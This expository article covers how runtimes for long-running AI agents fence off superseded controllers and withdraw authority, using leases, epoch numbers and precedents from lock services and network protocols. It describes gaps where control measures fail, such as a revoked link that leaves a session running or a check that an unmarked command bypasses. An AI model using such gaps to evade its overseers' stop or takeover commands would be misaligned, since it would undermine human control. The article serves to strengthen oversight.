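# Stopping superseded controllers and withdrawing authority in long-running AI agent sessions

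## Sessions, controllers and how a controller becomes stale

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by calling tools. It runs code, edits files or sends messages, reads the results, and chooses the next step. A person who requests a five-minute job can watch it finish, but some jobs now take days. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one research run of 85.5 hours and a seven-day run in a factory-building game. During runs this long, laptops go to sleep, connections drop, or a colleague takes the next shift, while the agent keeps working. The software that hosts the agent therefore needs a way to decide whose commands still count, and the people responsible for the agent need to know when its power to act has actually ended.

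A session is one continuing run of an agent, with its history, its pending work and the permissions it acts under. The runtime is the software that hosts the session, passes commands to the agent and carries out its tool calls. Many tool calls only read a file or do a calculation. Others have consequences outside the session, such as making a payment, sending a message or deploying new code to the servers that customers use. These actions are effects. They are the reason stopping a controller matters, since closing the session's window does not undo them.

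### Why a session outlives its client

In Prime Agent, for example, an open-source runtime from Prime Intellect, a background process called a daemon owns live sessions "independently of the client that created them", as Karten and colleagues put it. The client is the interface a person uses to see and steer the agent. The user can attach to a session, read its history, type something and detach without stopping the agent's loop. A session is running during a turn or a tool call, idle when it is in memory with no turn under way, and inactive when the daemon has unloaded it but can still restore it from disk. Prime Intellect's announcement, *Prime Agent*, adds that the daemon can recover a session whose worker process has crashed, using a log on disk and a snapshot of the agent's Python environment.

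When the client detaches, the runtime keeps the record of events, the tree of subagents that the agent has started, and queues of messages waiting for their recipients to become active again. Scheduled prompts, which Prime Agent calls heartbeats, still start new turns at set times with no person present. Most importantly, detaching a client does not remove access to files, the network or credentials, because that access depends on the environment in which the runtime operates.

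Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) make the same point about agents in general in *Always-On Agents*. They count permissions, credentials, open commitments and trigger conditions as part of the state an agent carries forward, and warn that a cached credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse. In the 435 works they coded, researchers focused more on accumulating and retrieving such state than on governing it or giving it up.

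How much a session survives depends on where its runtime is. Prime Agent's daemon uses a local socket, a connection within one machine, so a session survives a closed window but does no work while the computer sleeps. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can run in the cloud, where sessions continue with the user's laptop closed, or on the user's own machine, which must stay on. Cloudflare's *Long running agents* describes agents that last for weeks or months and wake on schedules or outside events. The platform may evict an agent from memory, which erases its timers and abandons its open network requests, so developers must store anything that matters. Cloudflare's *Agents SDK adds background sub-agents and a unified turn entry point* (2026) announces a later release that gives background subagents a durable owner that outlasts the turn in which the parent agent dispatched them.

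### Controllers and takeover

A controller is anything that may command a session, such as a user's client, a scheduler or another agent. It can be simple. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the controller is a small script that sends prompts to the coding agent Codex and checks whether the task is over. A command is an instruction that a controller sends to the runtime for the session, such as a new prompt, an approval or an order to stop. A command is distinct from its effect. After a controller sends "deploy", the runtime must accept the command, the agent must take its turn and at least one tool call must run before the server changes. A check at any of these steps could still block the change.

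In one example, a coding agent's runtime is on a server, and the user starts a session in the afternoon from controller A, a client on a laptop. The user types "deploy", but the network has just dropped, so the client queues the command on the laptop, and the user closes the lid. That evening the user opens controller B on another machine and takes over the session. The user finds a fault in the new code through B and tells the agent to fix it before deploying anything. The next morning the laptop wakes, and A reconnects and sends the queued "deploy" command.

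The only thing wrong with this command is that A is no longer in charge. It comes from the right person, from a known device, with a login that still works, and it was sensible when the user typed it. A takeover is the recorded event by which a new controller becomes the current one. Without that record, the runtime has no grounds for preferring B's instruction to A's later one. A stale controller is one that another has replaced, or that has lost its right to command, but that may still be sending commands. It need not be broken or hostile, and often nobody has told it about the change.

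Where a command is queued also matters. Prime Agent lets users queue prompts and commands to a session in any state. If "deploy" had reached such a queue on the server before the lid closed, the runtime would have accepted it while A was still current, and B would have inherited it as pending work. In the laptop example, the command is still on the laptop when B takes over, so the runtime first receives it from A after B has replaced A.

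A second device can join a session without taking it over. Anthropic's *Remote Control* documents a feature that links a Claude Code session on the user's computer to phones and browsers, and the user can send messages from all of them interchangeably. But one of those links can displace another. The terminal that loses the session then shows the notice "Another connection took over this session", and the user has to run a command to take it back. If someone resumes the same conversation in a second terminal, the link stays with the first until the user deliberately moves it. Karten and colleagues describe attaching and detaching in some detail but give no rule for refusing a client that another has replaced.

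### How a controller goes stale

The laptop is an example of a paused process that wakes. The process continues as if no time had passed because its memory is unchanged, including the stored flag that marks it as in charge. The same thing can happen to a program on a server. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) lists a lost controller or worker that later resumes as the case its protection against old commands is meant to handle.

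A network partition, which leaves both sides running but unable to reach each other, is a little worse. Controller A stays awake, so its user can keep issuing commands, which queue until the partition ends. Automatic reconnection, though usually helpful, then delivers them. Even a short network delay can make a command stale if A sends it while A is the current controller and B takes over before it arrives.

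A controller often becomes stale without any fault. For example, a user may continue the session on a phone and leave the old client open with a half-written instruction in it.

Finally, an operator may remove someone's access, such as when an employee leaves. A then becomes stale even though no B has replaced it. The difficulty is informing every service and session that the access has been removed. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a token, the digital pass that a program presents to a service, may remain valid long after the reasons for issuing it have changed, and that the services that accept it typically have no direct way to check with the issuer. According to Anthropic, removing a trusted device in Claude Code revokes its credential immediately, but an open session fetches changes to the organisation's policy only about once an hour.

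Schedulers are controllers too, and they can become stale. The Prime Agent release notes in NewReleases' *github PrimeIntellect-ai/prime-agent v0.3.0* record a fix for stale heartbeat jobs that reopened sessions after someone had archived, deleted or explicitly shut them down. Ending a session had not withdrawn the timer's authority to start a turn. The same notes list "session leases" among the changes but do not explain what the leases govern.

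### Why nobody can tell slow from dead

The runtime generally can't establish that A is dead before it lets B in. Suppose the server has received nothing from A for an hour. A's disk may have failed, or A may be healthy with its messages stuck in the network. The server has the same evidence in both cases, so any rule it applies must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them. Waiting longer doesn't solve this unless someone can guarantee a maximum delay. A time-out works with such a guarantee, but nobody can give one for a laptop with its lid shut.

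This is an old observation in distributed computing. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied processes that must agree on a single value with no limit on message delay, no synchronised clocks and no way to detect that a process has died. They proved that every protocol for this task has a possible run that never reaches a decision, even if at most one process fails and the network delivers every message correctly. The theorem is about agreement, and the inability to tell a dead process from a very slow one is part of the model they assumed. They added that such problems may still have practical solutions under more realistic assumptions about timing.

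*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) shows how to use a failure detector that makes mistakes. In the version it sketches, each process regularly sends a message that it is alive. If the message doesn't arrive in time, the other processes add the sender to a list of suspects. If it arrives later, they take the sender off the list and allow it more time in future. In many practical systems, premature time-outs eventually stop for long enough to get the work done. The paper's standard for a good algorithm is that a wrong suspicion may delay progress but must never produce a wrong result. A takeover between agent controllers should meet the same standard, so it should be safe even if A is alive.

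Agent systems often assume that a silent process is dead. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, a supervisor restarts the script if the process exits or if its activity log stays quiet beyond a set threshold. Marcus' *Resilience and Task Recovery System*, the design document of a framework that hands tasks to agents, warns that "Slow is not dead" and counts any tool call as a sign of life. It also aims to detect dead agents within seconds to minutes, which conflicts with the warning because a shorter wait catches more agents that are merely busy. A lease is a right to control that lapses at a set time unless the holder renews it. It fixes how long to wait, but it doesn't show whether a silent holder is dead or just slow.

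Chandra and Toueg mention in a footnote that Isis, a toolkit for distributed programs, handled wrong suspicions another way, by forcing the suspected process to crash, which made the suspicion true. A server cannot crash a sleeping laptop, but it can refuse whatever the laptop sends later, provided that each command carries a marker that dates it, such as an epoch number that rises with every takeover. The runtime then does not have to determine whether A was dead.

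### Replacing, cancelling and revoking

"Stop it" can mean several different things to the person who presses the button, and they bind different parties.

When controller B replaces controller A, the runtime must from then on accept B's commands and refuse A's. It must enforce this without relying on A's cooperation, because A may be asleep when the change takes effect. The session continues with the same credentials and pending work.

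A cancellation is a request to stop a piece of running work, and it applies to the code doing that work. In *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, the agent's code waits at a checkpoint between actions, and an operator's order to stop raises an error there. Genkit's *Background execution* describes an abort that raises an exception wherever the running task is currently waiting, and it instructs developers to pass the exception on after any clean-up. Both methods depend on the code reaching such a point and handling the error correctly. Omi accordingly specifies that an acknowledged cancellation means only that the system accepted and dispatched the request. The Prime Agent release notes describe an incomplete cancellation, caused by a bug, in which an aborted check left its detached processes behind. Cancellation also doesn't remove any controller's rights, so a controller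 that could start the task before can start it again.

Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission or credential before it expires. It requires the components and services that honour the permission to stop doing so, whichever controller makes the request, so it is only as reliable as their checks. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) claims that its enforcement point will block an action that relies on superseded authority, provided that the enforcement point has accurate, current information and no protected effect can bypass it.

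Removing a person's access to a session does not necessarily revoke the session's own authority, though the two are easily confused. According to Anthropic, if an organisation's policy stops allowing Remote Control while a session started from an ordinary terminal is connected, Claude Code disconnects the remote link and the session keeps running. The user can no longer steer the agent from a phone, but the agent can still do whatever it could do before, so the policy change does not end the work. If the session runs under the separate server command, the server stops and archives it.

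The laptop's "deploy" command has a different result in each case. If the runtime has recorded B's takeover and enforces it, it refuses the command from A but would accept the same command from B. If the user merely cancelled a deployment from the second machine, with no takeover on record, A's message in the morning is a new command and the runtime has no basis for refusing it. If an operator instead revoked the session's permission to deploy, the deployment service should reject the command from either A or B, though A might still get the agent to rewrite the code. Even then, a deployment that the service accepted the night before could still be under way. Until someone has accounted for it, the session has not reached quiescence, the state in which the withdrawn authority can cause nothing new and every earlier use of it is settled.

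## Leases: why a time limit does not stop a late command

A runtime that cannot tell whether a silent controller is dead can still set in advance how long to wait for it. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) worked out how to do this for files shared by several computers. They define a lease as giving its holder "specified rights over property for a limited period of time".

### How a lease works

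A workstation that keeps copies of files from a server may not notice when a copy goes out of date. The server can prevent this by granting a lease with each file. For the next ten seconds, say, nobody may change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can read its copy without contacting the server. After that, it must extend the lease before reading the copy again, and if the file has changed, it receives the new version. When another computer asks to change the file, the server requests approval from every workstation that holds a lease on it. If one doesn't answer, the server waits until that workstation's lease expires and then makes the change.

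In an agent session, a lease gives a controller the right to command for a limited term. The runtime grants the lease to controller A, which renews it for as long as it stays connected. If the renewals stop, the runtime can give control to controller B when the term ends, whether A has crashed or lost its network connection. Without a time limit, a crashed controller would hold the session indefinitely.

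Skipping the wait can instead leave a workstation using out-of-date data. Gray and Cheriton describe a version of the Andrew file system whose server let other computers change a file as soon as it lost contact with a workstation. The workstation, which contacted the server every ten minutes, could keep using its old copy until the next contact.

Both sides measure the term on their own clocks. If the server's clock runs fast, or the holder's runs slow, the server may give the right to someone else while the holder still counts its lease as valid. The opposite errors only cost extra messages. The clocks don't have to show the same time of day. As a minimum, Gray and Cheriton require a known limit on how far they drift, so that the server can send the term as a duration ("thirty seconds") and not as a time on the clock. The holder must also stop a little early:

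t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term that the server grants, and t_c is the part of it that the holder can safely use. The grant takes m_prop to cross the network and m_proc to process at each end, and ε is an allowance for clock error. If a grant takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the allowance is one second, A can safely use 28.8 seconds of a 30-second lease.

Laptops fit these assumptions badly because some timers stop counting while a computer sleeps. A client that relies on such a timer could wake from a long sleep with its countdown almost unchanged, which in Gray and Cheriton's terms is a slow client clock.

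### The laptop with a 30-second lease

An accurate clock does not solve the problem either. Suppose the laptop from the earlier example has a perfect clock and sleeps for 45 seconds instead of a night.

| Second | Event | Controller on the runtime's record | Controller on A's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The runtime grants A a 30-second lease | A | A |
| 1 | A checks its lease, finds 29 seconds left, and pauses just before sending "deploy" | A | A |
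| 30 | The lease lapses | None | A |
| 31 | B takes over with a new lease | B | A |
| 46 | A wakes and sends "deploy" | B | A |

A's client checked the lease before sending the command, and the check was correct. But the laptop paused between the check and the send, and when it woke, the program's next step was to send the command. Adding more checks would shorten the gap but not close it, because the laptop could still pause after the last check and before the send.

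The runtime can still refuse the command at second 46 if it checks who the current holder is whenever a command arrives. This check is what stops A, while the lease only allows B to take over. The runtime must also be able to tell A's commands from B's, and it can't use the user's login for this because both clients share it. A downstream deployment service can't make the same check because it has no record of the lease.

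A command can also arrive late without any pause. If A sends "deploy" at second 29 under a valid lease and the network delays the message by 17 seconds, it also arrives at second 46. Jepsen, which tests whether distributed databases provide the guarantees they claim, points out that even a lock service with perfect crash detection would not prevent this. A lock holder can send a message and then crash, and that message can arrive after one from the next holder.

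### Kleppmann's case against timed locks

*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016), the best-known statement of this problem, began as a review of Redlock, an algorithm for locks with a time limit that uses the in-memory database Redis. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that avoid repeated work from locks that protect correctness. Failure of the first kind means a computation runs twice and costs a few cents more, while failure of the second may corrupt a file or give a patient the wrong dose of a drug. His argument concerns only locks that protect correctness.

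A process can pause for longer than its lease. Many language runtimes occasionally halt a program to reclaim memory, and some of these halts have lasted several minutes. A program may also pause because it is waiting for data from a slow disk, other programs are using the processor, or someone has suspended it by accident. The database HBase once had a bug of this type.

He adds that a check just before the write doesn't help, for the reason shown in the table. Network delays can also be long. In one incident at GitHub, packets arrived about 90 seconds late. He therefore concludes that client code that relies on a timed lock is unsafe whichever lock service it uses. The resource itself has to refuse late writes, so he proposes a fencing token, a number that increases each time the lock is granted (the subject of the next section).

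The rest of Kleppmann's case is about Redlock. A Redlock client asks five independent Redis servers for the lock and holds it if at least three agree. If one client gets the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3, and the clock on server 3 then jumps forward, that server's share of the lock can expire early. A second client can then get the lock from servers 3, 4 and 5, so both clients have a majority. Kleppmann also describes a client that pauses while the servers' replies are on their way and reads them only after the lock has expired. He notes that algorithms designed without assumptions about timing generally become slower when timing goes wrong but never make an incorrect decision. He argues that Redlock can make one because its safety depends on short delays, short pauses and reliable clocks.

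### Sanfilippo's reply

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and Redlock and writes as antirez (2016), replied the next day and disputed the premise about clocks. He argued that Redlock only needs processes that can count five seconds with an error of, say, ten per cent, and he thought computers could clearly do that. Administrators can avoid changing the clock manually and have the time service correct it gradually. He did accept that Redis should switch to a monotonic clock, which nobody can set forward or back.

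He also rejected the example of the client that pauses while it waits for the replies. A Redlock client reads the clock before it contacts the servers and again afterwards, and discards the lock if too much time has passed. He was right about this, and Kleppmann conceded in the comments under the article that he "had overlooked that additional clock check", but added that it changed little. A pause after the final check, a slow network between client and resource, and the dependence on clocks were all still problems.

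The third dispute is over the rising number. Antirez found it strange to require a resource that can reject late writes, since anyone who has such a resource hardly needs a strong lock. Many resources can't reject them anyway, such as when people use locks to call another company's service or move physical objects. Where a resource can compare values, he argued, the long random value that comes with each Redlock is enough. The client stores its value in the resource when it starts work, and later makes its change only if that value is still there.

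This protects a file better than it enforces a takeover. If A stored its value before the pause, B has since replaced it and A's change fails, as it should. But if A paused before storing anything, it resumes and overwrites B's value, and B's change fails instead. The file is intact, but the change that takes effect comes from the controller the user replaced. Random values have no order, so, as Kleppmann explained to a commenter, a resource that receives a value for the first time can't determine whether it came from the newest holder or an old one that has just resumed.

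Both sides agree that a client delayed after its last check will go on to use an expired lock. The reply answers that every lock with a time limit has the same weakness. This is a fair defence of Redlock against its rivals, but it concedes that a time limit does not stop a late command. The two sides still disagree about how far to trust clocks and whether it is reasonable to require resources to check anything. Neither disagreement affects A's command at second 46, which arrives late even though every clock is right.

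### Evidence from etcd

For locks that must be correct, Kleppmann recommends services built on a consensus algorithm, in which several servers agree on one record. A later guide, antirez's *The Redlock Algorithm*, gives the same advice and names etcd, a small database that other systems use for coordination. Consensus makes the record of who holds the lock more reliable, but it does not stop a holder that resumes after its lease expires from sending a command.

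In Jepsen's tests of etcd 3.4.3, the database met all its guarantees about stored data, even when the testers paused servers, cut the network and shifted clocks, but its locks were less reliable. With leases of one to three seconds, two processes could usually hold the same lock at once within a few minutes of testing, even in a healthy cluster. In another test, five processes took turns under the lock to read a set of numbers, add one number and write the set back about a second after reading it. With two-second leases and a pause every five seconds, about 18 per cent of confirmed updates were missing at the end.

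The failures were partly due to a bug that let a client receive a lock even if it had lost its lease while waiting in the queue. The etcd team fixed the bug and agreed that its documentation had been misleading, since a paused or disconnected holder may use a resource at the same time as the new holder. The failure rate shows that this overlap is easy to produce, but it comes from very short leases and deliberately frequent pauses, so it doesn't predict how often an agent runtime would go wrong.

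### Choosing the length

A shorter lease lets B take over sooner, but it needs more renewals and makes false expiry (a working controller losing its right because its renewals came late) more likely. Gray and Cheriton favoured short terms. In their trace of a workstation recompiling software, ten-second leases needed a tenth as many messages to keep copies up to date as a check on every read would. Total server traffic was only 4.5 per cent higher than with leases that never end. For a slower network with a 100-millisecond round trip, they calculated that responses would be 10.1 per cent slower with ten-second leases than with endless ones, and 3.6 per cent slower with 30-second leases.

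Renewal traffic matters less for controllers. A client that renews three times per term sends 8,640 renewals a day with a 30-second lease and 864 with a five-minute lease, neither of which is a burden for one session. The main tradeoff in choosing a lease length is between slow takeover and false expiry. With a 60-second lease, A would have kept the session through its 45-second sleep. But if A had crashed just after renewing, the user at B would have waited a full minute to take over.

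A runtime could let B break the lease early, and a user sitting at B would probably want that. But A could then no longer rely on its lease, even after checking that it hadn't expired. Gray and Cheriton make this criticism of an older Xerox file system, writing that its leases in effect had a length of zero because clients could break each other's locks without the holder being reliably told.

The Redlock guide advises a term well above the expected length of the operation and gives 10 to 30 seconds as common values. A long-running agent may work for hours, so its controller has to keep renewing. antirez's *Distributed Locking with Redis* includes a script that extends a lock only if the stored random value is still the caller's, so a client that has lost the lock can't regain it by renewing. But a client left open on a phone can renew automatically all day and keep everyone else out, much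 as Gray and Cheriton's idle workstations would go on extending leases on files they weren't reading.

### When a lease is enough

A lease is enough by itself when two active controllers would at worst waste some work. If two schedulers both start an agent that reads the day's logs and writes a private summary, the owner pays for two summaries. Here Kleppmann recommends a simple lock on a single Redis server, with a clear note in the code that the lock may occasionally fail. Jepsen likewise considers etcd's locks fine when used for performance but risky when used for safety, and the Redlock guide lists avoiding duplicate jobs and enforcing approximate rate limits among the suitable uses.

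Whether a lease is good enough for an agent session depends on the tools the agent has. A lease that was good enough while the session could only read logs is no longer good enough once someone adds a tool for making payments. Duplicate commands are also harmless only if both controllers are working toward the same result. In the laptop example, B's user has told the agent to fix the code before deploying anything, so A's "deploy" at second 46 contradicts the current instruction, and carrying it out even once would be a mistake.

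## Epochs: how a runtime refuses a superseded controller

To refuse A's late "deploy", the runtime must detect that the command was issued before B's takeover. It does this by checking the epoch marked on the command, a number that increases with every takeover. If A controls the session in epoch 7 and B's takeover starts epoch 8, the runtime refuses any command marked 7 that arrives after the takeover. The fencing token Kleppmann proposed for locks works the same way.

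Hazelcast's *FencedLock* describes a lock that gives each new holder a higher number. The first client to take the lock sends 1 with its requests to an outside service. Once the next client has sent 2, the service refuses anything marked 1. etcd distributes two small programs, a client and a storage service, that reproduce a paused client's late write. The write fails because its version number no longer matches the stored one.

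### Taking over and accepting commands

During a takeover, the runtime raises the epoch and records the new controller in one database transaction, a group of reads and writes that takes effect completely or not at all. It tells B that the takeover has succeeded only once the new record is on disk, where it will survive a crash. From then on, B's client attaches epoch 8 to every command. When a command arrives, the runtime checks its epoch and adds the command to the session's queue in a single transaction.

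```
take_over(session, caller, expected_epoch, request_id):
    begin transaction
        s = read(session)
        if caller may not take over s:       return DENIED
        if s.results has request_id:         return s.results[request_id]
        if s.epoch != expected_epoch:        return STALE
        s.epoch = s.epoch + 1
        s.controller = caller
        s.results[request_id] = s.epoch
    commit to disk
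    return s.epoch

accept(session, caller, epoch, command):
    begin transaction
        s = read(session)
        if epoch != s.epoch:                 return STALE
        if caller != s.controller:           return STALE
        add (epoch, command) to s.queue
    commit to disk
    return ACCEPTED
```

The caller is a client whose identity the runtime has already verified. The expected epoch is the one the caller means to replace. If two people press "take over" at once and both name epoch 7, one gets epoch 8 and the other gets an error, and can check who took over before trying again. The request ID lets a client retry safely after a lost reply. If the runtime commits B's takeover but the connection drops before B receives the reply, B's client can resend the request with the same ID and get epoch 8 again, without starting epoch 9.

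This gives an invariant: once epoch n+1 is installed at a component, that component accepts no command from epoch n. The database makes the takeover and the acceptance of a command behave as if one ran before the other. If the acceptance comes first, the command was still current when the runtime accepted it. If the takeover comes first, the acceptance transaction reads n+1 and rejects the command because its epoch doesn't match.

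The invariant doesn't cover commands the runtime accepted before the takeover, and B inherits them. Each queue entry keeps its epoch, so the runtime can at least show B's user which pending commands came from A and hold them until the user approves or deletes them.

### The laptop with epochs 7 and 8

In the overnight example, A's client marks "deploy" with epoch 7 when the user types it. B takes over in the evening and starts epoch 8. In the morning, A's client reconnects and sends its queued commands, and the runtime refuses "deploy" because epoch 7 is older than the current epoch, 8.

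This depends on when A's client marks the command with an epoch. Some clients might fetch the current epoch on reconnecting and attach it to everything in the queue, so yesterday's instruction would be marked 8 and appear current. The pseudocode would still reject it because the caller is A and the recorded controller is B, but a runtime that compared only the epoch numbers would accept it.

The invariant holds separately at each component, which leaves a gap when there is more than one. Suppose the laptop wakes that same evening, just after B takes over, and A's client can send deployments straight to the deployment service, which keeps its own copy of the session's epoch.

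| Second | Event | Epoch at the runtime | Epoch at the service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | B takes over | 8 | 7 | B is the current controller |
| 1 | A's "deploy", marked 7, reaches the runtime | 8 | 7 | The runtime refuses it |
| 2 | A's "deploy", marked 7, reaches the service | 8 | 7 | The service accepts it |
| 3 | The service learns of epoch 8 | 8 | 8 | |
| 4 | A's client sends "deploy" to the service again | 8 | 8 | The service refuses it |

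The acceptance at second 2 does not break the invariant, because epoch 8 was not yet installed at the service. But the accepted deployment is still the one B's user had ruled out.

One remedy is to install the new number everywhere before declaring the takeover complete. *gNMI Support for Multiple Client Roles and Master Arbitration* (Chen, Shakir and colleagues, 2018) applies part of this idea to gNMI, a protocol for configuring network equipment. It requires a new lead client to send a request containing only its number as soon as it takes charge, so that the device has the number before any real work begins. An agent runtime could send epoch 8 to the deployment service in the same way and wait for the reply before telling B that it has control. If the service is unreachable, the runtime must either delay the takeover or go ahead and warn the user that one component may still accept commands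 from A.

### Highest seen or exact match

A receiving component can remember the highest epoch it has seen and refuse anything lower, or it can look up the current epoch and refuse anything that differs. Google's lock service, Chubby, supports both rules. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) explains that a server can check the number attached to a request against its up-to-date copy of the lock's state or, to avoid keeping a connection to Chubby open, against the most recent number it has observed.

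The rules give different answers when B has taken over with epoch 8 but the deployment service has so far seen nothing above 7.

| Command marked | Service keeps the highest epoch seen | Service looks up the current epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 7, from A | Accepts it | Refuses it |
| 8, from B | Accepts it and remembers 8 | Accepts it |
| 9, by mistake or forgery | Accepts it, then refuses B's commands | Refuses it |

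The first rule needs no contact with the runtime, so it keeps working when the runtime is down, but it protects B only after B's number has reached the service. It is also vulnerable to a number that is too high. The second rule avoids both problems if the lookup returns the current record. A service that checks for an exact match against an old copy, with 7 still on file, would accept A and refuse B. Chubby guards against this by delaying any change to a file's metadata, which includes the lock's number, until every client that may have an old copy has discarded it or lost its right to use it.

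An agent runtime that issues the epochs already has the current record, so it has no reason to use the weaker rule for its own commands. Services outside the runtime may only be able to store the highest epoch number they have received.

### How a check can be present and still fail

The most common way to lose the guarantee is to check the epoch and write the command in separate steps. Suppose the runtime reads the session's record, finds epoch 7, and approves A's command. B's takeover then commits. A few milliseconds later, the runtime writes A's command into the session's queue, although the session is now in epoch 8. The check was correct when it ran, as was the laptop's check of its lease. The fix is to make the write itself conditional, in effect "add this command if the session's epoch is still 7".

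Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the same kind of race in the server-reservation code of *DHSched*, a system for assigning live video sessions to servers. When competing requests read the number of free places, checked it and then wrote a reservation as separate steps, they overfilled the server in 35.3 per cent of simulated trials with two requests and in every trial with 64. They never overfilled it when they did all three as one indivisible step. The trials forced the requests to compete, so the percentages don't predict how often an agent runtime would hit the problem.

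A timestamp makes a poor epoch. Suppose A takes over at 18:00 through a server whose clock is five minutes fast, and receives the epoch 18:05. B then takes over at 18:03 through a server with an accurate clock, and receives 18:03. A service that keeps the highest epoch it has received will refuse B's requests and accept A's, possibly for the rest of the session. Two takeovers within one clock tick would also receive the same epoch, so a service that compares only epochs could not tell the controllers apart. An epoch therefore has to count takeovers, and the natural place to increment it is in the transaction that performs the takeover.

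The counter must also survive a restart. If the runtime keeps it only in memory, a restart resets it to zero, and seven takeovers later the runtime issues epoch 7 a second time. A leftover command from the first epoch 7 would then pass any check that compares only the number. A receiving service can also lose its record of the highest epoch when it restarts. Under the highest-seen rule, it then accepts the first epoch to arrive, even if that is A's. Burrows notes that applications can build their own small lock servers on top of Chubby, and that these need to store very little beyond a counter that only rises and survives a loss of power. Restoring a session from an old backup can also lower the counter, and a durable disk alone does not prevent that.

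### Precedents in lock services and networks

Chubby uses sequence numbers to guard against requests that arrive after their sender has lost the lock. Burrows thought adding these numbers to every interaction in an existing system would take too much work, so Chubby adds them only to interactions that use locks. A lock holder can ask for a sequencer, a short string containing the lock's name, the mode in which it is held, and a generation number that increases each time the lock goes from free to held. The holder passes the sequencer to any server whose work the lock should protect, and that server must reject the request if the sequencer is no longer valid.

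A Chubby lock does not itself block access to anything, so protection depends on the receiving server. For servers that can't check sequencers, Chubby offers what Burrows calls an imperfect alternative. If a lock's holder fails or becomes unreachable, Chubby prevents anyone else from acquiring the lock for a set delay of up to a minute. A one-minute delay would be long enough for a message stuck in the network for 45 seconds, but not for a laptop asleep overnight.

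Network engineers faced a problem closer to that of agent sessions. Their controllers are programs that tell switches how to forward traffic, and a switch may connect to several in case one fails. In OpenFlow, a protocol for controlling switches, one of them can be the master. The Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch Specification Version 1.3.5* (2015) defines a 64-bit number, generation_id, which the controllers raise whenever they choose a new master. A controller includes this number in any request to become master or move to a read-only role. The switch discards the request as stale if the number is lower than the highest it has seen. When the switch accepts a new master, it moves the old one to the read-only role and refuses its later attempts to change anything.

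OpenFlow is weaker than the pseudocode above in one respect. Only requests to change role carry generation_id, so for ordinary commands the switch relies on the role it has stored for each connection. Controllers start in a third role, "equal", which gives them full power to make changes, and the switch must ignore generation_id when a controller requests that role. Read literally, the rules would let a demoted master request the equal role and start writing again. The Foundation leaves this to the controllers, advising that none should be in the equal role if only the master is to make changes. The specification's pseudocode also marks the stored generation_id as undefined when the switch starts up, so a restarted switch accepts whichever number arrives first. The switch doesn't notify the old master of its demotion, since in most cases the master is no longer reachable.

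P4Runtime, a later protocol for programmable switches, had a different weakness. The Open Networking Foundation's *P4Runtime Specification* (2020) lets every controller read from the switch but only one at a time write to any given part of it. Each controller sends a number, election_id, and the one with the highest becomes master. Bas (2020) writes in *Announcing the P4Runtime v1.2 release* that when the master disconnected in version 1.0, the switch promoted the controller with the next highest number. Engineers from Google and the Foundation reported that this could give write access to a controller that a network failure had cut off from most of the others.

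Suppose three controllers are numbered 5, 4 and 3. A network failure separates controller 4 from the other two, and the switch then loses its connection to controller 5. Under the old rule, the switch promotes controller 4, even if the other two are electing a new leader with the number 6. Version 1.1 removed this automatic promotion. According to p4lang's *Releases*, the switch now has no new master until some controller announces a number higher than any seen before. Because the switch never goes back to an old number, it may spend some time with no controller able to change it.

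If B disconnects from an agent runtime while A is still attached, A should get the session back only through a new takeover, as epoch 9. A's queue may hold commands from epoch 7, and A's user may not know what B's user decided.

P4Runtime also requires a switch to finish all earlier writes before it selects a different primary (the later name for the master), according to the rule quoted in a forum post, *Set up roles for multiple (and remote) controller connections in BMv2*. Nokia's *Supported P4Runtime RPCs* describes election by the highest election_id in the company's SR Linux network software, so the scheme is in commercial use.

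Of these network protocols, gNMI is the closest to what an agent session needs, because every request that changes the device carries the number. The device stores the largest number it has seen, accepts a request whose number is equal or larger, and refuses a smaller one. However, the 2018 draft is inconsistent about requests with no number. Chen and colleagues write in the overview that the device rejects them, but under their detailed rules it accepts any request that omits the arbitration fields, so a client written before the feature existed can bypass the check. An agent runtime that adds epochs to an existing product will face the same question, and it must treat a command without an epoch as stale for the invariant to hold.

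### Two designs from 2026 that fence workers

Jarmak (2026) generalizes the idea in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. Each piece of work has an ownership epoch, which rises when the scheduler reassigns the work to a different worker. An ordinary retry keeps the epoch but gets a new attempt number. Only a worker with the current epoch may commit a change at a protected boundary, such as the head of a code branch, the ledger of work, or the adapter that performs outside actions. A superseded worker's commit must fail there, even if the worker is still running and has behaved correctly. Likewise, a late completion report must not mark the work as finished.

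Jarmak argues that a check in the scheduler is not enough, because the problem is that the scheduler's record of which workers are alive is wrong. She also warns that having the current epoch only entitles a worker to have its change evaluated, and the change can still fail its tests. One database that records epochs in transactions is enough for a small fleet. The support for the rule is an argument from older systems. Jarmak cites Chubby as its historical source and says that this is a coordination mechanism, not evidence about agents.

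DHSched includes measurements, but from a different kind of session. Wang and colleagues describe a service in which GPU servers, called workers, turn streamed text into a talking video avatar. When the service moves a session to another worker, the old worker's program and video connection stay alive for a while. If both workers kept receiving text, both would keep generating video.

The session's record contains an epoch, the worker selected to run the session, and the worker that is currently active. To move a session, a dispatcher raises the epoch, names the new worker and clears the active field in one update, which succeeds only if the epoch is still the one the dispatcher expected. The new worker starts its program and then claims the session, which makes it active. The component that hands out text releases each item only if the requesting worker's epoch matches the record exactly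 and the record names that worker as both selected and active. Between the update and the claim, no worker receives text, so the avatar may pause briefly, but it never has two owners.

Checking every item could add a lot of overhead, so would a single check at the handover be enough? Wang and colleagues simulated 100,000 randomised runs for each of several weaker schemes.

| What the system checks | Runs that broke single ownership |
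|---|---|
| The assignment only | 99.9% |
| The worker's claim, once | 99.4% |
| Every item, by the worker's name alone | 14.0% |
| Every item, by the worker's name and epoch | 0 |

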